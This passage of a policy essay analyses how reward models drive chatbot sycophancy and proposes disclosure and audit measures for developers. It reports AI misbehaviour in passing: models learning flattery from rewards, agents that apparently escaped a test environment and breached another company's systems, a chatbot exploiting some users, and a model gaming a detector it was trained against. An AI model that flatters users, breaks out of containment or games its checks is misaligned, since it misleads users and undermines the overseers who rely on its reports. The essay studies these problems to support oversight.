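Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement by adding pressure from the user to factual questions. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses, wrongly, that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

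Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer by asking "Are you sure?"

The researchers then divided the prompts into those where agreement had scored higher and those where correction had, and tested best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses. As N grew, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second.

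Some of this success was guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the responses. But the gap was measured on responses that one model had been instructed to write, and it predicted what happened when the reward model picked from another model's ordinary responses. An outsider might therefore learn something by measuring the gap on a substitute for the real base policy.

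The agreeing and correcting responses may also have differed in style. A model told to support the user probably sounds more encouraging, and a reward model may score encouraging responses higher whether or not the facts are right. The researchers acknowledge this and didn't control for length or sentiment.

Best-of-N selection has its own version of the theorem, which holds exactly and doesn't assume ideal training. It uses only the ranking of the responses, so the scale of the total reward doesn't matter. For the best of two, the change in the rate of agreement works out to

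p × (1 − p) × (2q − 1),

where q is the chance that an agreeing response outscores a correcting one (ignoring ties). If the base policy agrees 30% of the time and q is 60%, picking the better of two responses raises agreement by 4.2 percentage points.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is more limited. The paper finds that an open model is more sycophantic after PPO training than before. But it reports this only for all the prompts together, so the result doesn't show that the gap predicted which prompts would draw more sycophancy.

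### When the sign misleads

Under strong optimization, a few very high rewards can reverse the direction that the reward gap predicts. In an earlier example, agreement rose even though the average rewards favored correction, because a small share of the agreeing responses were charming and scored very high. Rare high-scoring corrections can have the opposite effect. Suppose every agreeing response earns 1 point, while 95% of corrections earn 0 and the other 5% earn 3. The gap is 0.85 in favor of agreement. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, agreement rises to 37% at β = 1 but falls to 13% at β = 2, where the corrections that earn 3 receive most of the probability.

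A developer could avoid this mistake by comparing the averages of exp(β × reward) instead of the average rewards. But those averages can't be summed across components, so an outsider couldn't use the weights to combine them as in the table above. They are also hard to estimate from small samples. If one response in a thousand gets an enormous reward, a sample of 64 will probably miss it, even though such responses will come up in training that generates millions of responses.

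The measurement also requires someone to name the behavior and recognize it reliably. That was easy for OpenAI once it knew to compare the rewards of responses with and without creature words. Sycophancy is harder to detect because a user may only hint at a belief, and a chatbot can endorse that belief by what it leaves out.

A flawed detector causes more trouble if the developer also uses it in training. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making agreement more frequent. In the example with a gap of +0.2, a penalty of 0.2 points returns agreement to 30%. They haven't tested this correction, and they warn that a model may learn to exploit the mistakes of a detector it is trained against.

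Finally, the theorem treats every prompt separately, and the simple prediction failed for ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. The Nerdy reward's gap was zero without the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins became more common without that prompt too.

### Whether best-of-N results carry over to reinforcement learning

The clearest test of the reward gap used best-of-N selection, but developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a measurement can predict the results of one method much better than those of the other.

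Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. On most prompts, a reward model must give its highest score to the one good response among four. The researchers tested 113 reward models this way, then had each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other tests. Average scores on the benchmark and on those tests correlated at 0.87.

They also trained a version of Tülu 3 with PPO, once with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A comparison model trained directly on the preference data, without a reward model, averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced models about as good as that comparison model. The benchmark scores were therefore roughly useful for identifying poor reward models, but not for ranking the decent ones.

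Some reward models with high benchmark scores barely helped. This was clearest when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, such as when a reward model built on Meta's Llama Instruct was used to train the Tülu policy. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for a reward model to train a policy well.

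Even if a developer truthfully published a high benchmark score next to the entry "helpfulness, 0.5", outsiders would not know how good the resulting chatbot was, let alone how much it flattered people. A reward gap is more relevant to flattery because it concerns a specific behavior. But I would want the sign test repeated with reinforcement learning before relying on it for a deployed chatbot.

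### Forecasts from the training data

In 2026, two groups tried to forecast behavior from training examples without first training a model on them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, studied data that looks harmless but teaches a preference. For instance, fine-tuning on examples that seemed unrelated to pandas made a model more likely to name the panda as its favorite animal. Neither a keyword search nor a language model that read the examples detected the risk.

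The researchers ran the examples through the original model and averaged its internal activity at the end of each one. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activity while it answered questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, named each target.

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
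| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast got the direction right for three of the four targets, but it missed most of the increase for Reagan and predicted an increase for New York City when mentions of it almost disappeared. Even these results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because they depend heavily on the multiple used, and Wang and colleagues tried a range and reported the best result. Someone making a real forecast would have to choose the multiple without knowing the outcome, and would also have to know which preference to ask about.

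In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found a way to search for behaviors that no one has named. They studied Dolci, an open collection of about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts such as refusals or religious texts. From the same exponential formula, they reasoned that training on the pairs should strengthen features that appear more in the preferred responses and weaken those that appear more in the rejected ones.

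They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model directly on the pairs and compared its responses before and after. The forecasts explained 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed. For forecasts about particular kinds of prompts, the figure fell to 58%. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may have been too little to change the model noticeably. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the 90% doesn't measure how well the forecasts would work on unfamiliar requests.

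The forecasts for particular prompts revealed problems that an overall average would miss. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) reports that the team expected training on Dolci to increase sycophancy, but tests showed almost no change overall. Sycophancy did increase in one narrow context, where the model began praising users who asked nonsensical physics questions that sounded profound. A developer who published one reward gap for all prompts could accurately report a figure near zero without disclosing this increase.

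Another group of examples involved requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish with the smell. The preferred responses contained the scene, and the rejected ones were refusals. After training, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. Evaluators would be very unlikely to design a test for this in advance.

Goodfire is building the method into a product, so it has an interest in presenting it well. But it did test the method on a behavior with a known cause, by adding mentions of goblins to some of the training responses. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, often in unrelated contexts, and the method identified the cause in the data. The company also admits that it could only partly remove the physics sycophancy and another problem, made-up web links in responses on sensitive topics.

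Making these forecasts required much more than a description of the dataset. According to the Allen Institute for AI, which released Dolci, the researchers used the individual preferred and rejected responses, checkpoints saved during training, the training recipes and a standard set of tests (Ai2, 2026). The individual responses let them trace an increase in compliance with harmful requests to specific examples, such as a prompt that disguised a request for illegal drugs as fiction.

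## The least disclosure that would support outside prediction and checking

Large commercial developers are unlikely to publish as much as the Allen Institute for AI did with Dolci. The least they would need to disclose depends on what an outsider wants to know. For example, checking a promise about return visits requires different records from predicting flattery. The table lists the four questions an outsider may have and the least information that would answer each. It is an original analysis, not taken from any law or published proposal.

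| Question | Least information that would do | Who must hold it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use a particular signal? | The code that computes rewards, the data behind each reward model, and records of how the company chose which model to launch | A confidential auditor or a regulator | Anything the company kept out of its records |
| Will training make a behavior more or less common? | The total reward gap for that behavior and its rate in the base policy, for each kind of prompt | The public | Effects on prompts where the reward doesn't apply, and reversals under strong optimization |
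| How large will the change be? | The behavior's rate before and after training, on the same prompts | The public, with an auditor repeating the tests | The rate in real conversations |
| Which behaviors has nobody named yet? | A large sample of training responses with their scores, and the model before and after training | Auditors or vetted researchers | Behaviors that appear only in situations unlike training |

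Reward weights have no entry of their own. The code contains them, and the total reward gap already includes their effect.

The table lists measurements rather than predictions for the size of a change, because testing the model before and after training takes less work and is more accurate than calculating the change from the exponential formula. But the results are available only after training, so the developer has to publish them before launch to warn anyone in time.

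### A package of seven items

A developer could answer much of the table by publishing the following.

1. What each component scores, where its data came from and which prompts it applies to.
2. The reward gap for each behavior on a fixed list, by component and kind of prompt.
3. Each component's measured share of the training signal.
4. The optimization strength, β, and the measured divergence from the base policy.
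5. Test results for models trained with each new signal removed.
6. Results of behavior tests before and after training.
7. A dated log of changes, including the measurements that decided which model to launch.

In the version of the food-truck example where the correctness scorer can't check sales forecasts, the developer would report that, for business-advice requests, approval contributes a weighted gap of +0.06 in favor of flattery and every other component contributes zero, so approval supplies all of the training signal that separates these responses. The components and weights are the same as before, but readers would now have a clear warning that the reward favors flattery on these requests.

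Optimizers such as GRPO learn from differences between responses to the same prompt, so a component's share of the training signal can be defined as the covariance of its weighted score with the total score across those responses, divided by the variance of the total. The shares add up to 100%. In the earlier example of a primary signal joined by an unrelated one, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4, the primary signal's share falls from 100% to 36%. If the two signals tend to disagree, with a correlation of −0.5, its share falls to 23%. Developers should report shares for each kind of prompt, because an average over mostly mathematical prompts could hide that approval supplies nearly all of the signal on personal advice.

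Removing signals one at a time from the finished combination can reveal problems that testing each signal separately misses. Suppose the earlier company, which has a 15% limit on agreement with false beliefs, adds a humor signal to its tone and conversation signals, and humor has the same effect as conversation. Each signal passes the test alone, but a model with all three agrees with false beliefs 87.0% of the time. Removing the tone signal lowers the rate to 53.8%, and removing either the humor or the conversation signal instead lowers it to 47.6%. No single signal accounts for the excess, since the model stays above the limit whichever one is removed.

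These training runs are the most expensive part of the disclosure package. Three new signals require three extra runs, and the developer should repeat at least some of them because changing only the random seed can change a model's behavior. The developer could save money by using a smaller model, at the risk that the results don't apply to the full-size one.

The choice of which behaviors to list matters more than the reward gaps, removal runs and behavior tests, because these cover only the listed behaviors. A developer that wrote its own list could leave off whatever it expected to look bad. That would be harder if the list had to include everything the developer tells the model to avoid in its published rules.

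### Applying the package to the April 2025 update

Three of the seven items could have alerted experts to the problem with the GPT-4o update, even though OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. From a description of the new component, experts would have learned that it came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Ryan Lowe could have given his warning about such data before the launch instead of after it.

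The measured shares could have shown the primary reward signal losing influence, which is what OpenAI believes happened. A reader could have noticed this without thinking about flattery, and could then have asked what behavior the primary signal had been limiting, which the shares alone would not have shown.

A log of changes would have listed memory and fresher data. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes about what had changed. A log that also had to include the evidence behind the launch decision would have shown expert testers' doubts alongside the favorable A/B tests.

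The reward gaps, removal runs and behavior tests would probably have missed the sycophancy. Engineers who removed the thumbs-up signal would have had no measure of sycophancy, so they would have compared the models with and without the signal on the usual evaluations, where the update looked good. They might also have found that users preferred the model with the signal, and taken this as a reason to keep it. Publishing β would have helped little, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a change in optimization strength was the problem.

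A list of behaviors based on OpenAI's own rules would have made these items useful, because it would have included sycophancy, which the Model Spec already discouraged. The company was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its launch process. With sycophancy on the list, staff could have used the thumbs-up scorer to score a few hundred pairs of candid and flattering responses before any training. They would also have needed an older model for comparison, because the March version of GPT-4o already flattered users.

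A warning is useful only if someone has to act on it. OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' unease. Afterwards it promised to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also promised to publish known limitations with each incremental update.

Finding the goblin metaphors before launch would have required searching the training responses and their scores, because a fixed list would have missed them.

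### Reward Reports and the Georgetown recommendations

Earlier proposals cover parts of this package, mostly in words rather than numbers. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) proposed a document that a developer would revise for as long as a system is in use. The developer states which metrics are in the reward, which it only monitors, and why it left those out. It also describes how it scaled several terms into one total, whether its data sources have changed, and which engineering tricks had a surprisingly strong effect. Where possible, it compares the behavior that other designs would have produced. The report ends with a changelog and a list of events that would trigger a new review, such as a metric leaving its safe range.

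Developers would also list metrics they use to tune the system but don't include in the reward, which would cover the A/B tests OpenAI used to choose among versions of GPT-4o. The last item in the package is based on this idea.

Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve using people's feedback. Their questions included whether Meta judged performance by conversation length or by the ratio of negative to positive feedback, how often it would retrain the model, and which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline. These would have been good questions about ChatGPT in April 2025. But a developer could truthfully answer the question about scaling with "we tuned it by experiment", and no one could predict anything from that answer.

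In November, Georgetown Law (2025) published recommendations on sycophancy by three former federal officials. They want independent audits that government agencies conduct or can at least review, and results of sycophancy tests before each release. They also want companies to search their training data for "implicit or explicit rewards for agreement or flattery", run controlled experiments on whether longer memory makes sycophancy worse, and publish the specific changes they make to data, fine-tuning and evaluations after detecting sycophancy. The officials doubt that companies will do this voluntarily, because it may conflict with how the companies make money.

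Searching for rewards for flattery is close to measuring a reward gap, but one of the suggested questions, what percentage of training data rewards agreement, flattery or emotional reinforcement, could produce a misleading answer. Suppose agreeing earns 0.1 points more than correcting on 90% of prompts and 2 points less on the other 10%. The company would have to answer "90%", yet the average gap is −0.11 points. If the base policy agrees equally often on both kinds of prompt, weak training would make agreement rarer overall. A company could avoid this confusion by reporting the size of the gap along with the percentage.

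### Public release, confidential audits and regulators

Public release is best for averages and descriptions, which reveal little about any one user. It lets people with different concerns, including experts the company wouldn't have thought to consult, look at the same facts. But readers can't check whether the numbers are true.

An auditor with access to confidential records can check claims that outsiders can't check from public information alone. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public transparency alone can't establish trust in the most capable AI systems, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the next level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At the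 highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

Brundage and colleagues list records that auditors might need, including saved versions of a model, training documentation, computing records and decision logs. The list isn't meant to be complete, and it doesn't name reward models or records of their scores. An auditor would need both to check the reward gaps and shares in the package. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that audit findings lapse when the facts behind them change, which would happen often with a chatbot updated as frequently as GPT-4o.

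In simulations, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*) found that how much access an auditor needs depends on the task. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the information available to them. In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. More queries helped a good deal, but access to the classifier's internals helped only slightly. In another task, the auditor had to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's output for a different input. With access only to final predictions, the auditor did no better than chance, however many queries it made. It improved only with access to the model's raw scores and internal activity.

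Measuring how often a chatbot flatters people resembles the first task, so outsiders can do it without help if they ask enough questions. Checking a developer's account of its training is more like the second task. The comparison is loose because Goyal and colleagues didn't vary access to training records. They do cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with a model's parameters and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

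Auditors often get far less than this. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Auditors could not verify a reward gap under those terms.

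A regulator can compel answers and punish false ones, which neither a reader nor a hired auditor can do. Regulators in Europe and the United States already have some power to ask about training.

### What the law and the new pledges require

European law comes closest to requiring developers to state what a chatbot was trained for. *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the goals they designed a model to pursue and to explain how its various parameters matter. The annex doesn't mention reward weights, though a regulator might read "parameters" to include them. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also describe their evaluations, the results, and any adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning.

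Official guidance suggests that a short answer may be enough. Companies that sign the Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter* commit to keeping this documentation, and the Code's *Model Documentation Form* recommends about 400 words for the whole training process. Its sample answer covers post-training in one sentence, which mentions "a dataset of human preferences" and the aim of aligning the model with human values, but no reward component, scorer or weight. OpenAI could probably have given much the same answer for both the March and April versions of GPT-4o. The form has a checkbox for user data, which could at least prompt a question about thumbs-up ratings. Companies give this part of the form to the EU's AI Office or national authorities only on request, under rules that protect trade secrets.

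In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, to answer much more detailed questions about companion chatbots. Its definition of a companion covers programs that simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support or professional advice, so it can include a general chatbot. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to submit sworn answers covering the period since January 2022.

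None of the FTC's questions mentions reward signals, but one may be harder to evade than a request for a list of them. It required companies to describe any feature, design or practice that was meant to make chats longer or more frequent, did so, or was likely to. A developer that had trained its "user approval" scorer on return visits, for example, would struggle to leave that out of its answer. The FTC also asked for research on engagement, which it defines to include A/B tests.

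The FTC also asked how companies assessed each updated version with "materially different or improved" features or capabilities. A company could argue that a subtle personality update didn't qualify. The public may learn little about any one company from the answers, because the FTC reports confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form.

In the newest commitment, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to each hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 "to monitor model safety" and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters report of December 4, 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors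 must finish.

The White House describes the controls as ways to monitor alignment in critical areas and to stop models from unexpectedly accessing digital systems. Flattery is a different kind of problem, and the reported commitments don't mention training rewards. An auditor could still ask for reward gaps, but the company could apparently refuse.

### Trade secrets, privacy and gaming

Developers have good reasons to keep some of their training secret, since a competitor could copy a reward model, a set of prompts or the code that combines rewards. But a competitor would learn very little about how to build a better chatbot from a gap of +0.06 in favor of flattery. It would learn more from measured shares, such as how heavily the developer relies on user ratings, so the developer might publish ranges for those and show the exact figures only to an auditor.

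Even a company's internal auditors don't need access to everything. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that wider access to model parameters or training pipelines could raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. But it says that withholding organization charts and policies weakens an audit, while full access to them risks only modest harm to the company's reputation. Reward gaps and change logs seem more like organization charts than model parameters in these respects.

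Auditors can sometimes make up for limited access with more data. Goyal and colleagues tested lie detectors for four language models, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer. A company worried about its secrets could therefore offer auditors more queries instead of internal access. But extra queries did not help the auditor who saw only final predictions and had to catch manipulated answers, so substituting queries for access works better for measuring a chatbot than for checking its developer's honesty.

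User privacy is a stronger reason for withholding the raw data, especially thumbs-up ratings on personal conversations. Publishing averages avoids most of the problem if each average covers a minimum number of users. An auditor could examine the conversations on the company's premises. Using invented conversations would protect privacy completely, but could miss users like the 2% whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to exploit.

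In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the related proposal that AI companies report how often harmful outputs occur in real use, as social media platforms do. This takes only a small sample of conversations, and software can do much of the sorting before people judge the difficult cases. If 1% of advice conversations contain serious flattery, for instance, a random sample of 10,000 would usually put the rate between 0.8% and 1.2%, provided reviewers can recognize flattery reliably. Such a report would show how often chatbots flatter real users, which tests on fixed prompts can't. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to object that the results could embarrass them, and respond that the reports are meant to assess how well companies are doing.

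People could also exploit published details. An attacker could use a released safety scorer to search for dangerous text it misses, and a group that knew how heavily ratings count could flood the company with thumbs-up clicks. This differs from how people exploit X's ranking formula, since a user gains nothing by scoring well with a reward model that is used only in training. These risks are reasons to publish the gaps but give only auditors access to the scorers.

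If the test prompts are public, a developer can train its chatbot to answer those well and change little else. An outside body could prevent this by keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly.

### Why tests of the finished chatbot don't settle what it was trained for

A parent who wants to know how often a chatbot endorses bad plans can mostly rely on behavior tests, without knowing how it was trained. These tests pick up the effects of memory, fine-tuning data and chance. If a regulator could require only one item in the disclosure package, behavior tests would be the best choice.

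Tests still cover only the behaviors and situations that someone thought to try, and they can't verify a company's promise about what it optimizes for. Suppose a chatbot ends 40% of its responses by offering to do something more. The developer may have rewarded return visits, raters may have found such offers helpful, the writers of the fine-tuning examples may have liked to end that way, or the base policy may have picked up the habit from internet text. OpenAI's statement that it doesn't optimize for time spent would be hard to reconcile with the first explanation and compatible with the other three, but the chatbot's responses could be identical in all four cases.

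A company can also break its promise without noticeably changing the chatbot. If a reward for return visits supplies 1% of the training signal, its effect may be too small for any practical test to detect. The company would still have used that reward, and it could raise its weight in the next version.

### How an auditor could find an omitted component

In the simplest check, the auditor takes a sample of responses from the training records, scores them with the disclosed components, applies the weights and compares each result with the total the optimizer received. The table shows an invented example.

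| Response to the food-truck owner | Total from disclosed components | Total in the training records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about the forecast | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Warns and offers a checklist | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Praises the plan and asks a question | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Praises the plan and suggests talking again tomorrow | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The differences vary enough to reverse the ranking. They are largest for the responses that most encourage the user to come back, so the auditor would ask whether the company had left out a reward for return visits. If every difference were 0.05, there would be little concern, because a bonus that is the same for every response cancels out when responses are compared.

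This check finds nothing if the company hid the signal inside a disclosed component. A "user approval" scorer that learned from return visits would still produce matching totals. To catch it, the auditor has to examine what the labels in the scorer's training data record. If the company no longer has that data, the auditor can give the scorer pairs of responses that differ only in a closing invitation to return. A consistent gap in favor of the invitation would be suspicious but not conclusive, since ordinary raters may like invitations too.

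A dishonest company could also falsify the recorded totals. To check them, the auditor could load a saved version of the model, repeat a few updates using the disclosed rewards, and compare the result with the next saved version. Small differences are normal because computers round numbers differently from run to run, but larger ones would need an explanation. The company should hand over all the saved versions before the auditor chooses which stretch of training to repeat. The auditor could also check computing records, since an undisclosed stage of training uses computer time that the company has to account for.

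None of these checks would reveal that a company had picked the model that users returned to most often. The auditor would need A/B test results, approval emails and interviews with staff to find that out.

A company that falsified all its records consistently might still deceive an auditor. Ruling that out would take the highest level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe, which no one can yet provide. Until then, an auditor can report having found no omitted component in the records and name the records examined.
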